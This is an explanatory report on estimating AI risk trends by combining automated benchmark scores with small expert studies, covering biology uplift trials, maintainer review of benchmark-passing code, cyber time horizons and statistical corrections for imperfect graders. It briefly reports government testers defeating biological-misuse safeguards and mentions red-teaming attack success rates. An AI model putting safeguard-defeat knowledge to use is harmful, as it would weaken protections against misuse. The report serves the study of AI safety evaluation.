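# Combining automated AI evaluation scores with small expert studies to estimate trends in AI risk

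## The two kinds of evidence and the quantity to be estimated

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), government institutes and independent researchers test AI systems for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone produce a virus or break into a computer network. Most of these tests are of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. New models appear every few months and a single result soon goes out of date, so decisions about safeguards depend a good deal on the trend, meaning whether the danger is growing and how fast.

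Two kinds of evidence bear on that trend. An automated score comes from a test that software runs and grades, sometimes using a second AI model as the grader. An expert study is a small study in which qualified people test a system, judge its outputs or measure what others achieve with its help. It may involve red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system show harmful behaviour or dangerous capability. Automated scores are plentiful but can be systematically wrong. Expert studies come closer to measuring what matters, but there are few of them, and each gives a rough figure.

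### One case of each

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publicly ranks AI agents, which are language models with software (a scaffold) that lets them use tools and work through a task in many steps. Its tasks come from nine benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a marking rule) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. A program starts hundreds of virtual computers, runs an agent on a task in each and records success or failure. An agent's score is its share of successes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports that 21,730 such runs with nine models cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, and that evaluation time fell from weeks to hours. By the time of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models.

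Repeating the exercise for a new agent costs a median of about $800 in fees for eight of the benchmarks, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), though a top model can cost $2,829 on a single benchmark. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the leaderboard because of the expense.

Tests of dangerous abilities take forms similar to the leaderboard's, although the leaderboard itself does not measure danger. The benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, include multiple-choice and agent tasks in virology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, plots successive models' results on AISI's biology and chemistry questions against the scores of human specialists, which were 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

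The expert study is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve on a task with and without an AI system. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Staff checked the samples against fixed criteria without knowing which group each sample came from.

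Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates. They calculate that at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

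METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the trial by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The account proposes a trial of this kind about every six months. Smaller studies are also hard to execute well and can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

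Building a good benchmark can cost as much as a trial. METR puts the cost at $0.4 million for one well-known virology test and $2.9 million for a broader set of biology tasks. Automated testing is cheap because running an existing benchmark on the next model costs little. But models overtake the human experts on most such benchmarks within months, and after that a score can no longer rule out much.

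### Score, capability and risk

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly. The 70% is a score, which describes how one model did on one set of questions under one way of marking. A capability is what the system can do across the situations the test is meant to represent, such as helping someone rescue a failing experiment. Risk is the probability and severity of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by multiplying how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm.

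If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million in damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. An AI model that doubles the chance of success doubles the expected loss. But if better policing halves the number of attempts in the same year, the expected loss stays at $10 million even though AI capability has grown. For this reason, Murray and colleagues object to AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for capabilities and measure those capabilities with benchmarks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves.

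In biology, a model's test score, its practical capability and the risk it poses can differ widely. METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A few months later, the laboratory trial tested a capability, helping novices through the practical work, and found no significant effect on completion. To estimate the risk, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the respondents knew the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. Asked to imagine a later trial in which language models raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they gave a median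 of 0.7%, a little more than double their estimate from before they knew the result.

A trend may describe any of these quantities, so whoever reports one has to say which. Automated scores alone show only a trend in scores. If experts have checked some of the marking, an analyst can estimate the trend in the true rate, θ, which is the share of outputs that experts judging carefully would count as successes. That rate applies only to the questions on the test. Estimating a trend in capability also requires evidence about what the test misses, and estimating a trend in risk requires figures on attackers, defences and damage as well. In each case, the path over time is a hidden trend, which analysts cannot observe directly and have to infer from data that contain errors.

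### Random error and bias

Random error arises from sampling, since a different hundred outputs would have given a somewhat different percentage. Variance measures the size of this error, and its square root, the standard error, expresses it in the units of the result. Random error shrinks as observations accumulate. Bias is error in the same direction every time, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

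An automated grader, the program or model that marks each output, creates bias when its two kinds of mistake fail to cancel out. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of true successes that it marks as successes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. A textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, gives the result to expect from such a grader, which in this notation is

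expected score = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ).

If the true success rate is 20% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, then in every 100 outputs it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 12 of the 80 failures. The score is therefore 30%, an upward bias of 10 percentage points.

Statisticians put the two kinds of error on one scale with the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

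mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The table compares 10,000 outputs marked by this grader with 100 marked by experts whose judgement is assumed to have no bias. All the numbers are invented. The variance of a share p among n independent outputs is p(1 − p)/n.

| | 10,000 automated results | 100 expert judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 30% | 20% |
| Bias² | 0.010000 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.000021 | 0.001600 |
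| Mean squared error | 0.010021 | 0.001600 |
| Its square root | 10.0 points | 4.0 points |

The large sample has more than six times the squared error of the small one. It is about as accurate as 16 expert judgements would be, and a million automated results would do no better, because nearly all of the error is bias. The large sample also looks more certain, but its 95% interval, roughly 29% to 31%, excludes the true value. The experts' interval is wider, from 12% to 28%, and intervals calculated this way usually contain the true value. Automated results can still be useful if their bias is small. With a bias of 1 point instead of 10, the same 10,000 results would be as accurate as nearly 1,400 expert judgements. The two samples would be equally accurate at a bias of just under 4 points.

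Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a real example, because they could later be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. The intervals from a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the larger survey was also less accurate in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses missed the official figure by 37% on average and one of 2,700 missed it by 14%.

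There is no official count of dangerous capabilities to check estimates against, so the expert study has to serve as the reference, even though it has its own biases. METR observes that the laboratory trial measured the models' ability combined with the participants' skill in using them. About 40% of participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for help, so the trial may understate what a more practised user could do.

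### Why a trend is a different problem

The comparison changes once the question is about change. Write b1 and b2 for the bias at two dates and θ1 and θ2 for the true rates. The difference between the two scores is

(θ2 + b2) − (θ1 + b1) = (θ2 − θ1) + (b2 − b1).

If the bias is the same at both dates, the last bracket is zero. For example, if the true rate rises from 20% to 35% and the bias stays at 10 percentage points, the scores rise from 30% to 45%. Both scores are wrong, but the 15-point rise is correct. If the bias instead grows from 10 points to 18, the scores rise by 23 points, and they would rise by 8 points even if the true rate had not changed. Such a change in bias over time is called drift, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish it from a change in the model's behaviour.

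If the bias is constant, the automated data measure the change far more accurately than the expert judgements do. With 10,000 automated results at each date, the standard error of the rise is about 0.7 points. With 100 expert judgements at each date, it is about 6 points, because the difference includes the random errors from both dates. The expert judgements give a more accurate estimate of the level at either date, but they give a more accurate estimate of the trend only if the bias changed by more than about 6 points between the dates.

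Bias can change over time, as it did in the Facebook survey of vaccination. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey overstated the growth in vaccination as well as its level.

A grader's bias can also change when the grader itself does not. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader in the illustration would turn a true rate of 35% into a score of about 41%. Its bias would fall from 10 percentage points to 6, and a true rise of 15 points would appear as a rise of 11. Percentage points are also an awkward scale for bias because a rate cannot go below 0%, so a bias of −10 points is impossible when the true rate is 2%. Many statistical models therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. They are 0 at a rate of 50% and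 about −1.39 at 20%. A rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.70 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% is an increase of 0.04. A bias that is constant in log-odds varies in percentage points as the true rate changes, so a claim that a bias is constant needs to specify the scale.

Usually nobody knows exactly how much the bias has changed. An analyst can express partial knowledge as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the data are seen and is then updated using the data. If the prior for the change in bias is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the automated estimate of the rise has a standard error of about 3 points, half that of the experts' estimate. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the experts' estimate is more precise. The value of the automated estimate therefore depends heavily on the evidence about the change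 in bias, and a few expert judgements at each date can provide some.

Ecologists faced the same problem earlier. *Estimation of species relative abundances and habitat preferences using opportunistic data* (Coron, Calenge and colleagues, 2018) studies common birds in the Aquitaine region of France. It uses 7,899 sightings by professionals, who followed fixed routes for fixed times, to correct the bias in 693,581 sightings by volunteers, who went wherever they chose. AI risk assessment has no agreed procedure for making such corrections. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that combining evaluation results, incident records and expert judgement would be desirable, and that finding principled ways to select and aggregate them remains an open problem.

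## How far automated scores and expert findings have differed

Software allows the most direct comparison of automated scores with expert judgement, because an automated grader and a person who knows the project can assess the same code. The comparison is less direct in hacking and biology, where the automated tests and expert studies measured different things and sometimes tested different models.

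### Code that passes its tests

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. A coding benchmark instead judges a change with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the changed code behaves as it should.

METR first compared automated scores with expert findings in August 2025, in its *Research Update*. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the automated tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, only four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as written. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one failed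 at the core of the task. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

That study was too small to show how often passing code is acceptable, since zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects, and they knew they were reading an agent's work.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (reports of faults or missing features) from 12 projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four were versions of Claude and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers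 who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review each one as they normally would, but without the project's usual automatic checks and ignoring missing tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a normalised rate of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

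After this normalisation, the automated score averaged 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the 68% baseline, which comes from 47 patches and has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's standard errors do not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch.

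The acceptance rate could not exceed the automated score, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for such mistakes hardly changed the results, although METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose test runs METR used, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

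Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Poor style matters to a maintainer, who has to work with the code for years. An attacker may need code to work only once, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to how far a test of hacking ability overstates danger. Each agent also had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

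### Whether expert-judged quality rose more slowly

METR also compared rates of improvement. The automated score gained 9.6 points a year more than the normalised acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the two may have risen equally fast. METR calls this weak evidence of a slower rise, and the estimate varies widely with the data included:

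| Data | Average gap in points (standard error) | Extra yearly gain of the automated score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, not normalised | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
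| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The acceptance rate may have risen more slowly than the automated score partly because it was lower on average. METR's figures imply that the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and the unadjusted acceptance rate by about 12.5, which are similar gains relative to their averages (49% and 55%). If the maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, the unadjusted gap between the two would have widened by about 17 points a year, close to the 15.5 that METR measured. A widening gap in points therefore need not mean that newer models have become better at passing tests without also becoming better at writing code.

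The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* tests whether the acceptance rate had risen at all. It fits a rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant to the five acceptance rates. It compares them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each shape to four language models' rates and predicts the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The constant had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. The post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

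The square roots of those errors are 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the typical misses of the best and worst shapes differ by less than 1.5 points. With so few models, a constant can also predict better than a line when the true rate is rising. Suppose that five models appear at equal intervals, that the true rate rises by 2 points with each, or 8 points in total, and that each measured rate has a random error of about 6 points, roughly what 95 issues give after normalisation. A fitted line would then typically miss the left-out model by 8.1 points and a constant by 7.6. The line does worse because its slope is estimated from four noisy values, whose errors carry into the prediction. The step had a separate advantage because the author chose its position after looking at the plot.

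The rising line's low score is therefore a reason to distrust any trend drawn through these five values, including a flat one. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *Are LLMs not getting better?* also appeared, pointed out that the series mixes top models with mid-range ones and that it ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, before what many users experienced as a jump in quality. Entropic Thoughts concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. *Notes*, METR's list of its shorter studies, runs to November 2026 and includes no newer measurement.

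*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people about routine code clean-ups that had passed automatic checks. Of the respondents, 86.2% were willing to accept one without further explanation if a person had written it, and 73.6% if an AI had. The survey measured stated attitudes rather than decisions on real code, but the difference shows why METR concealed the source of each patch. The concealment was imperfect because a maintainer could recognise an old human patch or a typical AI style.

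A fix can be merged without good evidence that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, found no association between whether a fix included a test and whether it was merged. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

One response has been to write the maintainers' standards into the grader. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes a benchmark it built with more than 20 maintainers, at about 40 hours of work per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark scores each submission against a weighted list of criteria and gives zero to any that fails an essential one. Cognition claims 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but independent maintainers need to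 check that claim.

### Cyber scores and the time needed to defeat safeguards

AISI's trends report has a different problem, because its long automated series and its expert results measure different things. The report draws on two years of government testing, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI found that the best models' success rate on cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' professional experience rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

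The expert results concern safeguards, the measures that developers add to prevent misuse. AISI's specialists timed how long they took to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. A model can become more capable and harder to misuse at the same time, so this result is consistent with the cyber results. However, neither measure can substitute for the other. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

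Two systems cannot establish a trend in safeguards, because a line through two points always fits perfectly and its error can't be estimated. If the increase continued at the same rate, the time needed for an attack would double about every five weeks and reach nearly 300 hours after another six months. AISI stresses that progress has been uneven, with some recent systems still failing against basic attacks while others took specialists many hours. Timing the attacks was still worthwhile because AISI's testers eventually defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, and a record of only success or failure would have shown no change.

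The estimated trend in the automated cyber scores has also changed. AISI summarises these scores as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. The trends report estimates that this horizon doubles about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, disclosed that an internal estimate in February had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

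The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. That range covers only one source of uncertainty, and neither the previous estimate nor the later models fit it. AISI also notes that only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the suite can barely measure the newest models. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. To keep models comparable, it limits how much text each may process per task, which understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

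Data from two other groups give similar doubling times. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement makes it less likely that the rapid rise comes only from AISI's choice of tasks. But all three estimates use METR's time-horizon method, so they would share any error in it. The trends report does not compare the cyber series with a trial involving human attackers, so the size and even the direction of the series' bias are unknown.

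### Biology scores and the laboratory trial

In biology, the automated scores and the laboratory trial date from the same months. The trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes questions on how to fix failing laboratory experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored over 80%. Other AI models marked the answers, and AISI acknowledges that such marking still needs work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, few novices completed the core tasks, and those with language models did so no more often than those with only the internet.

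The difference between the two results has no meaning, because a test score rates answers and the trial compares people. The trial offers some clues to why good answers helped so little. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that required DNA sequence analysis they often recommended wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison.

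The main result was also too imprecise to show that the models had no effect, since two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead of the group without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Someone who initially thought a doubling of the success rate was as likely as no effect would still give the doubling a probability of about one in four after seeing the result. These starting odds are illustrative, and the calculation treats the logarithm of the ratio of success rates as normally distributed. The trial is therefore some evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one.

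Other outcomes suggested a benefit. Success rates were higher with language models on four of the five tasks. For cell culture, the rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants reaching each step was higher in the language-model group for 21 of them.

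To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also depends on results from the others. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true factor exceeds 1. This factor applies to a single task and should not be multiplied across several. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Because the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing low completion rates, it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

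AISI's own studies with novices provide clearer evidence of a benefit. Non-experts who used language models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% succeeded with only the internet, 54% would succeed with a model, which is 2.7 times as many. Writing instructions is also easier than carrying them out. AISI reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard practical laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. That may be because people who are doing well ask more questions. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between consulting a model more and succeeding. The trends report does not include how often novices succeeded at the practical tasks without a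 model.

### Size, direction and stability of the gap

No single figure describes the size of the gap, which depends on the unit and the project even within METR's March study. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at a 50% success probability is about 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. The gap was 43 points for pytest and 18 for scikit-learn, and this 25-point difference is more than three times its standard error, so a correction estimated on one project could be badly wrong on another. Since a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, it is impossible to tell from the data whether pytest is a harder project or its reviewer was stricter.

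Automated results exceeded practical performance in the coding and laboratory studies, but they can also understate what a model can do. AISI spent two weeks working on the software around a leading model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, so the earlier score had been too low for the same model. A test can therefore set too loose a standard for success and also underestimate what a determined user could achieve, in which case the two errors partly cancel.

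Whether the gap between automated scores and expert findings is stable over time is the hardest thing to judge, because it takes expert results for several models. The biology trial pooled all its models into one result, and AISI timed its testers on only two systems for the 40-fold comparison. METR's study covers five models, but that is still not enough to tell whether the gap is changing. For models that led the field, METR estimated that the automated score rises 4.1 points a year faster than the score based on maintainers' judgement. If that is the true rate, distinguishing it from no difference in trend would require about 33 times as many reviewed patches, or a much longer series of models.

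## Correcting automated grades with a small expert sample

A gap between automated scores and expert findings does less harm if analysts measure it on the system being tested. Experts can label a random sample of the outputs that the automated grader has scored. Analysts can then use this calibration set, which has both expert labels and automated scores, to correct the grader's results on the remaining outputs.

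The simplest case is one system at one date. In this invented example, the system produces 1,100 outputs and an automated grader marks them all. Experts label a random sample of 100 and find 30 successes. The grader passes 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so its sensitivity q1 is 0.90, its specificity q0 is 0.80, and it passes 41% of the labelled outputs. It passes 42% of the 1,000 unlabelled outputs.

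The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 30% for the true rate, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The grader alone gives 42% with a standard error of 1.6 points, but the labelled outputs suggest that this estimate is about 11 points too high. The aim is to remove that bias while keeping the standard error below 4.6 points.

### Inverting the grader's errors

If p is the share of outputs that the grader passes, the formula given earlier for a grader's expected score becomes

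p = (1 − q0) + θJ,

where J is Youden's J, q1 + q0 − 1. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/J.

In the example, J is 0.70. The grader would pass 20% of outputs even if none were successes, and each percentage point of true success rate adds 0.7 points to the pass rate. The observed 42% is 22 points above 20%, so the estimated true success rate is 22/0.7, or 31.4%. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same relation between p and θ for attack success rates in red-teaming, where the grader labels whether each attack achieved its goal.

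Dividing by J also enlarges the random error. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the standard error would be 1.6/0.7, or 2.2 points. But they are estimated from 30 and 70 outputs respectively, which adds further error. Using a formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the full standard error is about 5.8 points, so the correction removes the bias but is less precise than the 100 expert labels alone. With these sample sizes, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the labels alone only if the grader is right on more than about 89% of both successes and failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that the advantage over human labels depends on the grader's accuracy and is clearest when the true rate is near 50%. At low rates, the estimator can give impossible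 values. If this grader passed 15% of the outputs, for example, the estimated true rate would be −7%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' result and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = expert mean on labelled outputs + λ × (grader's mean on unlabelled outputs − grader's mean on labelled outputs).

The bracket indicates whether the labelled sample happened to contain unusually few or many successes. In the example, the grader passes 42% of the unlabelled outputs and 41% of the labelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contained slightly too few successes. The estimate is therefore 30% plus λ times 1 percentage point.

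The number λ sets how far to trust that signal. In the original version of the method λ is 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, instead choose the value that minimises the variance:

λ = N/(N + n) × covariance of grade and expert label / variance of grade,

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number of unlabelled ones. For pass-or-fail marks the second fraction has a simple meaning. The experts accepted 27 of the 41 labelled outputs that the grader passed (66%) and 3 of the 59 that it failed (5%). A pass thus raises the probability of a true success by 61 points, and one extra point of passes should mean about 0.61 extra points of successes. The factor N/(N + n), here 0.91, reduces this slightly because the grader's mean on the unlabelled outputs has a random error too. The result is a λ of 0.55 and an estimate of 30.6%.

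The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the same formula with λ = 1/J if q1 and q0 come from the same labelled outputs, so the estimators can share one table. The last column gives the number of expert labels needed to reach the same precision without the automated grader.

| Estimate | λ | Result | Standard error | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 30.0% | 4.6 points | 100 |
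| PPI++ | 0.55 | 30.6% | 3.6 points | 163 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 31.0% | 4.3 points | 115 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 31.4% | 5.8 points | 63 |

The four results are close together, and the choice between them depends on their precision. The exact value of λ matters little near the optimum, since any value between 0.4 and 0.7 would keep the standard error below 3.7 points.

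A poor grader does not bias the estimate if λ is fixed in advance and the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples of the same population. The grader's mean is then the same in both samples on average, so the bracketed difference averages zero. PPI++ instead calculates λ from the same labels that enter the expert mean, so its estimate is only approximately unbiased, though the bias shrinks as labels accumulate. If the grader marks at random, its scores have no covariance with the experts' scores, so λ falls to about zero and the PPI++ estimate becomes the expert mean. In that case, the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero.

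Random sampling is essential, however. Suppose the experts had labelled only outputs on easy questions, where the true rate is 50%, and the grader's error rates were the same there as elsewhere. The grader would pass 55% of the labelled outputs, and with λ at 0.55 the estimate would be 50 − 0.55 × 13, or about 43%, far above the true rate of about 31%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 31%, because it uses only the error rates from the labelled outputs, not their success rate. This is its main attraction for anyone who hopes to reuse one calibration on later models, but it helps only if the error rates stay the same.

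Red-team findings rarely meet the sampling condition, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. Experts can still look at some kinds of output more often than others if each output has a known chance of selection. The analyst then weights each label by the inverse of that chance, so a label on an output with a one-in-five chance counts five times. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this method to platforms that use earlier answers to decide which two models people should compare next. They prove that some random selection has to continue unless the grader is perfect. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

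### How the estimators performed in tests

Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with true rates from 10% to 90%. The automated grader's sensitivity and specificity were 60%, 70% or 80%, and experts labelled about 20, 100 or 200 of the outputs. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and checked how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true rate.

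Intervals from the uncorrected scores missed the true rate far too often, while all the corrected ones contained it at least about as often as they should. Where sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those with λ fixed at 1. With a grader that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when there were only 20 labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the methods rank the same way by precision in large samples for any imperfect pass-or-fail grader that does better than chance. As the table above shows, the best λ is never more than 1, while Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is always more than 1 and therefore further from the best value than λ = 1 is.

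The next test used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It covered 414 to 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and both were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With a random 10% of the human choices as labels, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for λ fixed at 1 and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six combinations of grader and rival, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate.

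The comparison does not include the plain average of the human labels. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, that average would have a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval. PPI++ was the best way to use the graders on these data, but using them seems to have been no better than averaging the human labels alone.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) runs similar tests on five human-labelled datasets, revealing 5% to 40% of the labels, with a minimum of 15. It too picks the labels at random, so its tests cannot show how the corrections perform when experts choose what to look at.

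### Bounds on the grader's errors

When labels are scarce, an analyst may not trust single values of q1 and q0 but still be able to give a rough range for each. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive such ranges from the labelled outputs. They treat every value of each error rate as equally plausible beforehand, update on the labels, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. In the worked example, this gives a sensitivity of about 81% to 94% and a specificity of about 74% to 85%.

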